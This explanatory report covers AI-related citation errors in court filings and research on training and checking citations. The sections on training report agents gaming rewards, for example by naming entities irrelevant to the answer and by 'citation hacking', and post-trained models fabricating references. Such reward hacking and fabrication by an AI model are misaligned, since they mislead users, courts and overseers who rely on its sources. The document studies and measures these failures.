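In December 2025 Rudy Renfer, an assistant US attorney in North Carolina, filed a brief for the Defense Department in a lawsuit over its health programme's drug coverage. He opposed the plaintiff's effort to add to the administrative record, which is the material an agency had before it when it made a decision. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina reviewed eight of the brief's citations. They refer to three real decisions of a federal appeals court, but all eight citations are wrong.

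Renfer quoted the *Ohio Valley* decision as holding that a court's review "is limited to" the administrative record. The opinion has a similar sentence, but it includes the word "typically", and the passage then explains why courts look outside the record in environmental cases. Renfer also cited page 296 of a volume for a decision that ends on page 295. The order describes the errors in enough detail to work out what each kind of check would have caught.

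| Check | Bad citations caught |
|---|---|
| Does the decision exist? | 0 of 8 |
| Does the cited page belong to it? | 1 of 8 |
| Do the quoted words appear in it? | 4 of 8 |
| Does it say what the brief claims? | 8 of 8 |

Three of the eight would pass every check except reading the opinion. One cites *Dow AgroSciences* as upholding a refusal to admit evidence from outside the record, but the cited part of the decision never discusses that question.

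Renfer first told the court he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake. At a hearing in March 2026, after the judge began going through the errors with him, he admitted that he had used AI to write the brief and had not checked the quotations. He said he had accidentally overwritten his own draft and panicked. The judge did not believe this, because the brief was not due for another week. The judge reprimanded him publicly but did not fine him because he had already lost his job.

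A footnote adds that the legal contentions in Renfer's filings were valid. A judge who knew this area of law could have accepted the argument without reading any of the three decisions. The footnote also explains why the court did not use Rule 11, under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal contentions have a basis in existing law. Renfer's contentions had such a basis, though not in the decisions he cited, so the court relied instead on its general power to punish abuse of its process.

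The order has small citation errors of its own. It cites Rule 11(b)(3) for the certification about legal contentions, which is in Rule 11(b)(2). It also puts *United States v. Farris* in volume 170 of the reports, while UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* gives volume 171, so one of them presumably has a typo. A lookup in the wrong volume would fail even though the case is real. Such errors are a nuisance, but they don't misrepresent the content of a decision.

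### *Leiske v. Kidd*: deleting the quotation marks

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, also in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the parties disputed whether the defendants had to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs in advance. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) described what happened after the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026.

On 27 January the defendants pointed out that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day Richard Rollo, who had signed the brief, told the court that he had used generative AI to revise the text and had not verified the citations before filing. He blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review and filed a corrected brief, which removed the quotation marks from the false statements of law but kept the statements.

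For example, the corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that people with a duty to act for an organisation almost always have a financial stake aligned with it. *Perconti* is about using a company's money for personal benefit and does not contain this principle.

The correction made the error harder to find by turning a false quotation into a paraphrase. A text search can expose a false quotation in seconds, but it can't test a paraphrase, because even a fair one may not share any phrase with the opinion. The corrected brief would therefore do better on a check of quotations without being any more accurate about the law.

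The defendants wrote back the same day to list the misstatements that remained. Rollo replied on 29 January that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced", and complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will answered that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations. The authorities' existence also did not answer objections to how the brief described cases such as *Perconti*. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes the matter as real authorities with false law attributed to them. That description fits the corrected brief better than the original, which according to Will also cited authorities that did not exist.

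Will ruled for the plaintiffs on the fee dispute on 2 February and left the question of the AI errors open. In July she ordered Rollo and his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to show why she should not punish them. She reasoned that a fictitious citation is not "existing law", so submitting one suggests a breach of Delaware's version of Rule 11, and that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check citations to a paralegal or a program. She told Rollo to explain why he had removed the quotation marks but kept the propositions, and to say whether he had personally read the decisions when he made the correction.

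In November, Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) records that the firm was not penalized. By Brinsa's account, Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was running its trial of the search tool he used. A junior lawyer and a paralegal had checked the citations, but Rollo neither verified the authorities himself nor rechecked the citations afterward. The firm had a written policy that an experienced lawyer must review AI output, and more than 200 employees had taken its AI ethics training. Will treated these safeguards as grounds for excusing the firm, but even with them in place, evidently no one compared the brief's description of *Perconti* with the decision.

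### Other incomplete repairs

Other lawyers, like Rollo, have left errors in filings they tried to correct. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, the AI model he was using, to fix them and filed the result without reviewing it. Seven quotations in the filed version were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) reports another case in which the corrected brief contained more fake cases.

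These repairs resemble how officials corrected the school recess reference in the American children's health report. In each case, someone had already identified a specific defect, and the person correcting it did not start again from the source.

A citation to a case that does not exist is easier to deal with, because there is no real decision to describe correctly. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. It removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. Removing only the citations would have left the arguments without authority. In another case, a firm asked to keep its brief on file with only the bad citations blacked out. According to ComplexDiscovery, the judges called this "effectively no sanction at all" and struck out the whole brief.

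The lawyer in *State v. Smith* said she had not used generative AI to write the section and could not explain where the cases came from. The court did not establish their origin, and it did not need to, because lawyers have to verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

A tracker of AI failures run by Axis Intelligence nevertheless listed the case as an AI incident. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) found that the entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but named generative AI as the system involved, although the tracker's own rules exclude judgments that do not establish where a false citation came from. The tracker's screening can require an exact quotation from the judgment, but an accurate quotation can still fail to support the category. In this case, the entry cited a real judgment for a finding the court had not made.

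### Research tools that retrieve real cases

Legal research companies sell AI tools that search a database of real decisions before they answer. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put about 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or was "misgrounded", meaning it cited a source that did not support the statement. The hallucination rates ranged from 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library.

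Those rates combine false statements with unsupported citations, so they don't show how often the tools invented a case. The order reprimanding Renfer cites the study for a different claim, that such tools "can regularly provide fabricated authority". The study tested products from 2024, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. Its design is still useful because it would count a real, working link to the wrong decision as a failure.

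Some rules for lawyers are less clear about whether they must check that a case supports the claim it is cited for. UNC Law Library quotes a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could read "accurately cited" as referring only to the case name and page number. The head of Renfer's office was clearer when he told his staff to verify "each quote or proposition" in the source with their own eyes.

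### What the Charlotin database counts

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who keeps a public database of court decisions in cases where generative AI produced false material. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* describes an early version with 121 cases. By 10 October 2026, the database had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software company Vaquill (2026).

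Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* distinguishes between fabricated authorities, false quotations, and misrepresented authorities, which are real but do not say what the filing claims. The mix of these errors varies a lot, as four entries show.

| Case | Fabricated | False quotations | Misrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, US, 2023 | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| 12 Os 124/25i, Austria, 2025 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
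| *Vechtel v. Gershoni*, Israel, 2025 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *Matter of Matos*, New York, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

*Mata* made invented citations notorious, but seven of its 18 listed defects were misrepresentations. An existence check would have found nothing wrong in the last two cases. In *Matos*, the only defects listed were three misrepresented decisions, and the court publicly censured the respondent.

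Fabricated citations were nevertheless the most frequent type of error recorded up to mid-December 2025, according to Social Science Space, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* reports invented cases or citations in 91% of American cases, based on 342 cases up to October 2025. This percentage counts cases, not citations, so *Mata* would count once, as a case with fabrications, and its seven misrepresentations would not affect the figure.

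The database probably understates how often AI-assisted briefs misreport real cases compared with how often they invent them. It includes a defect only if somebody notices it, a court writes about it and the court links it to AI. An invented case is likely to meet all three conditions, since a lookup exposes it and people associate invented cases with chatbots. A misdescribed holding is much less likely to meet them, because lawyers stretched precedents long before AI, and a judge who finds a cited case unhelpful may simply reject the argument.

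Suppose that a year's briefs contain 1,000 fabricated citations and 4,000 misrepresented ones, and that courts notice and record half of the first but only 5% of the second. The database would gain 500 fabrications and 200 misrepresentations, so fabrication would look two and a half times as common when it was actually a quarter as common. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real detection rates. But courts almost certainly miss a larger share of misrepresentations than of fabrications, so the database is better evidence that misrepresentation happens than that it is rare.

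### What an opponent adds

A court filing is usually read by an opposing lawyer who wants to find something wrong with it. That lawyer has to answer the brief, is paid to do so, and may already know the cases. A peer reviewer has much less reason to open a paper's sources. In both *Leiske* and *Fivehouse*, the other side found the errors first, and in *Leiske* it took five days.

An opponent does not have to find every error. Suppose that an opponent has only a one in eight chance of noticing each bad citation, independently of the others. The chance of noticing at least one among *n* is then:

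1 − (7/8)ⁿ

The chance that an opponent catches at least one bad citation is 66% for a brief with eight of them and 12.5% for a brief with only one. One confirmed error also gives the judge a good reason to check the rest. An opponent is therefore a good safeguard against careless briefs but a poor one against a single misstated holding in an otherwise sound brief. This probably affects the database too, since some misrepresentations may appear there only because an invented case elsewhere in the brief made the judge look closely.

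Checking citations is expensive. After two lawyers in Puerto Rico filed motions with at least 55 defective citations, the opposing firms asked for nearly $88,000 in fees, and the judge allowed $24,492, according to the ABA Journal. That is about $445 for each defective citation, although the fees presumably covered more than checking. Opponents can also miss the errors, as they did in a recent California case, where the court gave them no share of the sanction.

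The safeguard is weakest when the other side has no lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing* notes that the plaintiff who caught Renfer was representing himself, but Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors* reports that he was also a licensed attorney. Few people who represent themselves could have done the same. Law360's *Conn. Atty Fined $500 For AI-Generated Errors In Wage Suit* reports that a federal judge in Connecticut fined a lawyer $500 for a brief full of false citations, which she found could have misled an opponent without a lawyer. The judge in *Fivehouse* added that some clients cannot afford to have their lawyer read every case the other side cites, and that some judges lack the time to do it for them.

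Nobody argues against a judge's ruling until a party appeals, and by then it has already taken effect or persuaded others. Brinsa describes a bill introduced in New York in November that would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly use material fabricated authority in a ruling. It covers materially false descriptions of real decisions as well as nonexistent decisions.

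## Training models to cite: when the reward sees only part of the evidence

A developer can build a citation check into a model's training, where it affects the answers the model gives later. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a person or a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the cited sources exist, it doesn't favour answers whose sources support their claims.

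### GopherCite: quotations that had to exist

Developers have rewarded models for citing since WebGPT, which learned from people's preferences between cited answers, as Leung and colleagues recount in their comparison of citation verifiers. DeepMind's GopherCite separated existence from support unusually cleanly. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to answer a question with a short claim, the title of a web page and a quotation from that page. Google Search supplied the pages. The training had five steps:

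1. The team showed Gopher a few worked examples and had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotations. Paid raters picked out the good ones.
2. The team trained Gopher further on about 5,000 answers that raters had judged both plausible and supported.
3. Raters compared pairs of answers. From 33,242 comparisons, a smaller model, called the reward model, learned to predict which answer people would prefer.
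4. In reinforcement learning, GopherCite wrote new answers and the reward model scored them.
5. Raters judged answers from the improved model, and the cycle began again. The team completed six cycles.

An answer was "plausible" if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true.

A technique called constrained decoding kept quotations exact, so raters did not have to check that they were real. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after scoring every possible next token. GopherCite could choose any token while writing its claim, but once it opened a quotation, a program blocked every token that did not continue a passage in the retrieved pages. The program restricted page titles in the same way. Even without these restrictions, the model copied perfectly about 75%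 of the time after step 2. Because the program was an incomplete prototype, the team also penalized wrong titles, inexact quotations and empty claims during reinforcement learning.

A real quotation can still be useless as evidence. Menick and colleagues measured this by attaching different quotations to correct answers from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

| Answer and quotation | Plausible and supported |
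|---|---|
| Correct answer, random sentence from the right Wikipedia page | 3.5% |
| Correct answer, first sentence of the page | 19.1% |
| Correct answer, sentence with the closest wording | 51.3% |
| GopherCite's answer and quotation | 80.0% |
| Correct answer, passage chosen by a person | 83.5% |

All five rows would pass an existence check. The team trained the reward model to tell them apart partly with artificial examples. Each example paired the same answer with its proper evidence and with random sentences, and the team marked the version with the proper evidence as better.

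GopherCite's best version scored 66.9% on ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum that call for longer explanations. Gopher scored 20.7% on the same questions with only worked examples and constrained decoding. Gopher's quotations were just as real, so GopherCite's gain came from better answers and better choices of what to quote. Both test sets were small (115 and 121 questions), with margins of error of six or seven points at 90% confidence. The team also kept only ELI5 questions whose top human answer included a link, which probably made answers easier to support.

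GopherCite could also decline to answer when the reward model's score was low.

| Questions | Answering all of them | Answering about 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.0% | Over 90% |
| ELI5 | 66.9% | Over 80% |

If the figures in the last column were exactly 90% and 80%, declining 30 of every 100 Natural Questions would avoid 13 bad answers but lose 17 good ones. On ELI5, it would avoid 19 and lose 11. Abstention is therefore more useful on the harder questions, or wherever a bad answer does more harm than no answer.

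### Supported and still false

GopherCite was asked what drinking Red Bull gives you. It answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, and raters accepted the answer as plausible and supported. The question came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods. GopherCite's answers to the test were plausible and supported 59.3% of the time but truthful only 22.4% of the time. So at least 36.9% of its answers were plausible and supported but not truthful, which is more than three-fifths of the answers that raters accepted.

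Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a quotation can favour the false answer. There may be no web page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that gives the true answer would have nothing to quote. Gopher without quotations was truthful more often (31.0%) than the system with quotations, partly because it gave fewer informative answers and evasive replies count as truthful. The two systems gave answers that were both truthful and informative at almost the same rate (22.2% with quotations and 21.2% without).

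The raters and the reward model saw the quotation and the page's title, but not the page itself. Raters were told to favour answers that required less reading, for example because the evidence was shorter. This made rating faster, but it could reward a model for cutting out a qualification. A quotation from the 1980 opioid letter that left out the words about hospitals would still be verbatim, and a rater could not see what was missing. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not rule out cherry-picked quotations.

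### A reward with two terms

A simple reward for citing can have one term for existence and one for support:

R = 0.4 × E + 0.6 × S

E is the share of citations that lead to a real source, and S is the share whose source supports the claim. The weights come from *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a training method for research agents that weights its support score at 0.6 and the form of the citations at 0.4.

Suppose three policies (models in training) each write ten claims, with one citation per claim. The first invents references from memory, the second cites the top search result without opening it, and the third reads each source before citing it.

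| Policy | Real sources | Supporting sources | Reward with both terms | Reward for existence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents | 5 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| Attaches any real link | 10 | 2 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Reads | 10 | 9 | 0.94 | 1.0 |

Without the support term, attaching any real link scores as well as reading. The tie matters because a common training method, GRPO, compares each answer with others to the same question:

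advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. In a group of two readers and two link-attachers, the full reward gives the readers an advantage of +1 and the link-attachers −1. With the existence-only reward, all four answers score 1.0, so all four advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

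Readers and attachers otherwise tie under the existence-only reward, so any penalty for reading puts attachers ahead. For example, some developers give zero to an attempt that runs over a length limit. If reading causes one attempt in ten to run over, readers average 0.9 under the existence-only reward and attachers average 1.0. Under the full reward, readers still average more than attachers, 0.85 to 0.52.

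The existence term isn't needed to rank these policies, because a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. It is still useful early in training, when a model invents many references, because a program can calculate it exactly and with little compute.

The support term can also reward claims that their sources don't fully support. *DR Tulu* scores a claim 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, then takes the harmonic mean of that score and a second score for whether the sources are relevant. A claim that is only partly supported by a relevant source therefore earns two-thirds of full marks. *DEEPRUBRIC* instructs its judge to class a statement as fully supported if the source backs "most information" in it, so a claim that kept a finding but dropped one condition might pass.

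### What people reward when they need not read the source

GopherCite's raters had the evidence in front of them and instructions to judge it. People who use a chatbot normally have neither, so their approval is a weaker check. *Search Arena*, where users vote between two anonymous AI answers, collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025. The researchers then estimated how features of an answer were related to its chance of winning:

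P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + βx))

Here a and b are the general strengths of the two systems, x is the difference between their answers on some feature, and β is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The last column below shows how often an answer would beat one from an equally strong system if it scored one unit higher on the feature, on the study's normalised scale.

| Feature | β | Chance of winning |
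|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 56.8% |

Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant relationship with winning. For the last two rows of the table, a language model judged the citations in about 800 conversations. The effects are modest and correlational. Long answers have room for more citations of every kind, so people may partly have been voting for length. But votes like these would provide little training signal for a reward model to score a supporting citation above an irrelevant one.

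Ding and colleagues came closer to measuring cause and effect because they randomly assigned participants to see relevant citations, random ones or none. Average trust on a scale of 1 to 10 was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant.

After adjusting for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random ones scored 0.27 points lower, about 0.13 above no citations at all. Ding and colleagues say the increase held even for random citations, but the group sizes and the spread of the ratings imply a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the 0.13 could be due to chance. Li and Aral's larger experiment, in which invented links raised trust as much as valid ones, is better evidence that people reward citations they haven't checked. Even the "relevant" citations in Ding's study had not been checked for whether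 they supported the answer, since a program found them by searching Google after ChatGPT had written it.

People who checked citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because they already had doubts. Their trust averaged 7.55 for answers whose random citations they had checked, but finding a random citation did not lower their trust in the chatbot's later answers. If raters behave the same way, finding one random citation would reduce a model's reward very little.

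### Rewarding only the final answer

Many search agents learn from a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. An agent might still learn to cite well, because finding the right page helps it answer. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) compares three such agents with their shared base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The researchers gave each model a question and five passages and asked for one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from one of the model's sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one case, the starting model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still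 among the passages.

Across three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, the planted words moved a pooled 12.9% of the starting model's citations, and 12.0%, 13.4% and 15.4% of those from the three trained agents. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that rewarding correct answers does not make citing more honest. Their samples were large enough to reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so a small effect in either direction remains possible. They also describe roughly one citation in seven as unfaithful. The pooled rate is closer to one in eight, and it measures how easily a planted phrase can move a citation, not how often ordinary citations are wrong.

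Other studies have found small changes in both directions. *MCite-RL* (2026), which trains models on documents with images, reports that citation precision rose slightly without any reward for citing, levelled off, and then rose further once the reward covered citations. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, found that rewarding only correct answers made their agent's evidence worse. They used questions that require an agent to identify several unnamed people, places or things in turn, and broke each question into about ten facts. On questions that all the agents in the comparison answered correctly, the agent's cited pages supported an average of 6.2 of these facts before reinforcement learning and 5.3 afterwards.

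The agent had learned shortcuts, often working out the answer from the last few clues without checking the others. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a similar problem in medical agents, which retrieved evidence but then ignored it and guessed from memory.

### Rewards that test support

Zhang and colleagues then added a reward for supported facts. A fact counts if it passes three tests:

1. The answer names every person, place or thing that the fact involves.
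2. The cited pages fully support the fact, according to a model judge.
3. The fact connects to the final answer through other supported facts.

An attempt with a wrong final answer gets no reward. A correct attempt gets 0.7, plus up to 0.3 for its share of facts that pass, relative to the best attempt in its group. The best correct attempt can therefore get the full reward of 1.0 even if it supports only three facts in ten.

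With this reward, the agent's cited pages supported 6.6 facts on average, compared with 5.3 under the reward for correct answers alone. This was a small gain over the untrained agent's 6.2, but the reward had a larger effect on accuracy. The table averages the published scores for a smaller agent on four test sets.

| Training of the smaller agent | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.3% |
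| Reward for correct answers only | 28.7% |
| Reward for correct answers and supported facts | 36.6% |
| The same, without the connection test | 31.9% |
| The same, but also rewarding supported facts in wrong answers | 27.1% |

Testing support evidently made the agent search more thoroughly, since its searches and page visits kept rising during training while the other agent's fell. A reward for support can also do harm. In the last row, where wrong answers could earn the reward too, the agent ended up less accurate than it was before reinforcement learning.

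These results come from artificial questions with known answers, which a program can break into a list of facts in advance. Open research questions have no such list. The agents also improved on a test of research reports, but it graded qualities such as insight and readability, so the improvement doesn't show that the reports' citations were sound.

Rewards also differ in how much text the judge may search for support.

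| Method | Where the judge looks for support |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | All the pages cited anywhere in the answer |
| *Thomson* | The sources cited in the same paragraph |
| *DR Tulu* | The sources cited for that claim |

*Thomson* (2026) describes training for several kinds of model, including deep research agents, and marks a claim as uncited if its paragraph has no citations. Zhang's method, the most lenient of the three, can pass a fact whose citation points to the wrong page, as long as the right page appears elsewhere in the answer. A reader who follows the link beside such a claim will not find the evidence, even though the reward counted the claim as supported. Zhan and colleagues found that this kind of misattribution is common in research agents.

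*ATTRICITE* (2026) does not use a support judge. It gives a small model a passage from a published paper with a citation removed, lets it search a catalogue of papers, and rewards it for choosing the paper that the author cited. The model can choose only papers that it has retrieved, so every paper it cites exists. But the paper that the author cited may not support the passage. If about 17% of in-text citations are wrong, as in the medical studies, the reward would sometimes teach the model to repeat an author's error and would give it nothing for finding a better source.

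*Proof-of-Use* (2025) goes beyond checking support by testing whether an agent relied on its evidence. One part of its reward requires valid source numbers at each step. Another alters the evidence at some steps and rewards the agent for being sensitive to the change. This addresses the weakness Khan and Bhuyan found, where a model answers from memory and attaches a source afterwards. The source may still support the claim, so a support check alone would not catch this.

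### Gaming the reward

An agent games a reward when it raises its score in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Zhang and colleagues observed this when they removed the connection test. Agents learned to name people or things that fitted a single fact but had nothing to do with the final answer. A page could support such a fact and still contribute nothing to the answer. Average accuracy fell by 4.7 points, but the researchers do not say how often agents gamed the reward.

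Other safeguards are meant to stop an agent from citing every page it finds in the hope that one of them supports each claim. Zhang's program reads at most 20 cited addresses per answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this tactic "citation hacking" and subtracts up to one point for irrelevant citations. These precautions make sense, but they are not evidence that agents had used the tactic.

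An agent can also learn to write claims that the judge wrongly accepts. Zhang's team compared their judge with people on 164 facts and found that it was right 95.1% of the time. The facts came from ten answers by an agent that had not yet trained against the judge, so the test could not show whether the agent learned to exploit the judge's errors during training.

### Whether rewards cause invented citations

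Training that rewards answers for looking well sourced may lead models to invent references. Naboulsi tested predictions of this theory on 900 questions, using twelve versions of open-weight models from before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the earlier versions, and the difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points.

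Naboulsi also built a preference model that scored answers only by surface features of their citations, not by whether the sources existed. It ranked the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A reward of this kind would therefore favour those models, though the result does not show that their developers used one.

Based on the theory, Naboulsi expected post-training to raise fabrication most on the questions where inventing a source was most tempting, but found no sign of that. A simpler explanation for the other results is that post-trained models follow instructions, so they supply sources when asked, even if they have no real ones to give. Naboulsi's verdict on whether fabrication is reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because the study never varied the reward.

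There is stronger evidence that leaving support out of the reward affects how well agents cite real sources, because Zhang and colleagues varied the reward. They compared a reward for correct answers with one that also tested support, but neither gave credit just because a source existed. Nobody appears to have trained otherwise identical agents, one rewarded only for citing sources that exist and the other for existence and support, and then compared how well their sources support their claims. The argument that the first agent would learn to attach any real link follows from the arithmetic of the reward, but how far a real model would go in that direction is unknown.

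## Automatic checkers: how well models judge whether a source supports a claim

Few reviewers open the sources that a paper cites, mostly for lack of time, so several research groups have built programs to do it for them. A support check takes five steps:

1. Isolate the claim that carries the citation.
2. Fetch the source.
3. Find the passage that bears on the claim.
4. Compare the claim with the passage.
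5. Grade the result, for example as supported, partly supported or unsupported.

A mistake at any step can produce a wrong verdict. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a checker built for manuscripts under peer review and reports how often each step failed.

### Where the steps fail

When a sentence says that one method is more accurate and another is faster, with a separate citation for each half, the checker has to test each source against its own half only. In eight manuscripts, RefVerifier assigned the right claim to a citation 86% of the time. Writers also mix their own examples and conclusions with what they took from the source. The program in *Understanding before verifying* therefore rewrites each claim before searching, dropping the writer's additions and starting the rest with "The study". With the same model doing the search, rewriting the claims raised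 the share of human-chosen evidence sentences the model found from 50% to 64%.

Fetching the source failed most often. RefVerifier obtained the full text of 57.6% of 992 references. The rate ranged from 86% in computer science and physics to 35% in biomedicine. Of the 421 references it did not get, 231 had no free copy anywhere. About 7% of the files it downloaded were not the cited work, so it had the right full text for only about 54% of the references. To catch wrong files, *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) compares a file's details, such as its title, authors and year, with the reference, even when the DOI matches.

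When a checker cannot get the full text of a source, it can wrongly report that the source does not support the claim. Reviewers who tried RefVerifier reported that for some paywalled papers it read only the free first pages and graded the claim "not supported", when it should have warned that it could not read the source. A failed lookup is also weak evidence that a source does not exist. Naboulsi found that database lookups agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because they could not distinguish an invented work from one missing from the databases.

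Some checkers read only the abstract, which makes the search easier. Mocan and colleagues' program put the right passage among its top three for 98% of claims when it searched abstracts, but for only 68% when it searched full papers. *Enhancing quotation accuracy assessment with Chatpdf* reports a similar figure for a commercial tool, which fully highlighted the evidence for 67.7% of 310 supported quotations. Full text helps only if the checker finds the right passages. In *Understanding before verifying*, small classifiers given poorly chosen sentences from the full text did no better than with the abstract. Huang and colleagues added full-text sentences to the abstract and got the best results by choosing those that most resembled the abstract.

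On 100 real biomedical citations, RefVerifier's model gave the right verdict 73% of the time when people chose the passages, and 64% of the time when it used the program's own top three. Both figures count "partly supported" as supported. In another run on the same citations, treating "partly supported" as "not enough information" lowered the accuracy from 72% to 32%, even though the model's verdicts were the same.

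Suppose that these rates, which come from different test sets, all applied to one manuscript and that the failures were independent. The share of citations that got through every step without a fault would be:

0.86 × 0.54 × 0.68 × 0.73 = 23%

The checker would still be right more often than that, because most citations are sound, so a guess of "supported" is usually correct. For the same reason, high overall accuracy is weak evidence that a checker finds bad citations. RefVerifier agreed with a human annotator on 71% of 145 citations in the eight manuscripts, but nearly all of those citations were well supported.

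### VeriCite: 1,453 citations and nine kinds of error

VeriCite, which Liu and colleagues released in November 2026, tests only the last two steps. It pairs 1,453 citations, mostly about machine learning, with passages from the cited works. Of these, 504 are correct and 949 are wrong in one of nine ways. Eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had to label each citation as correct or as one of the nine types of error.

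The score for each label, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's uses of the label that are right) and recall (the share of citations with that label that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. In thinking mode, where a model reasons before it answers, the models averaged 53.5% on the ten labels. When Liu and colleagues merged the nine error types, leaving only "correct" and "incorrect", every model scored above 89%. The averages below are calculated from the published thinking-mode scores.

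| Label | Citations | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence in the source | 431 | 0.96 |
| Correct | 504 | 0.82 |
| Wrong number | 85 | 0.81 |
| Opposite meaning | 92 | 0.68 |
| Garbled technical term | 47 | 0.52 |
| Wrong entity | 116 | 0.49 |
| Overgeneralisation | 74 | 0.41 |
| Too specific | 61 | 0.37 |
| Partial evidence | 25 | 0.31 |
| Other | 18 | 0.01 |

Apart from the small "other" group, the models did worst on errors that keep much of the source's meaning. One such error is overgeneralising, as when articles cited the 1980 opioid letter without mentioning its hospital setting. Another is naming the wrong entity. In a real example, an article made a claim about diabetic macular oedema but cited a source about diabetic retinopathy, a related eye disease. The models may have scored low on these errors without missing them, because a model that calls an overgeneralisation "partial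 evidence" has still flagged the citation.

The 89% overstates how well the models would do on a real paper. Liu and colleagues gave them the passage, so they could not fail at fetching the source or searching it. Annotators created most of the errors by deliberately distorting correct sentences, and authors' own mistakes may be less clear-cut. The "no evidence" type makes up 431 of the 949 incorrect citations (45%), and a model can often recognise it from the topic alone. For instance, one published article cited a study of moth pheromones for a claim about organic materials in electronics.

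The merged scores also conflict with the scores in the table. Merging the error types leaves the "correct" label as it was, so its F1 should not change. The best model's F1 for that label was 0.86. Even with a perfect score on "incorrect", its average could not exceed (0.86 + 1) / 2, or 93%, but the paper gives 96.4%. The merged scores of all eight models exceed the limits calculated this way. The scores for individual labels match the ten-label averages, so the mistake is probably in the merged figures. If so, the models' real scores for distinguishing correct from incorrect were between about 80% and 90%.

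Some of the answers counted as models' mistakes are disagreements with the annotators about how strict to be. Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked out that a dataset had 278 more annotations than an earlier one, then accepted a citation that said 300 as "a reasonable approximation". The annotators had labelled the 300 as a wrong number, but many readers would agree with the model.

### Errors that authors really made

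Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, built a test from citations as authors wrote them. Five life sciences students labelled 3,063 citations of 100 highly cited papers. They found major errors in 18.0% of the citations and minor errors in 21.2%, a total of 39.2%. That total is more than twice the average in the medical journal studies, partly because the team added an error category for citations too ambiguous to show what the writer had taken from the source. If those 417 citations count as sound, the rate is 25.6%.

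The students often disagreed on the accuracy labels. Even after practice, their kappa was 0.31, compared with an average of 0.73 in the medical journal studies. The team then reconciled and reviewed the labels, which should have made them more reliable.

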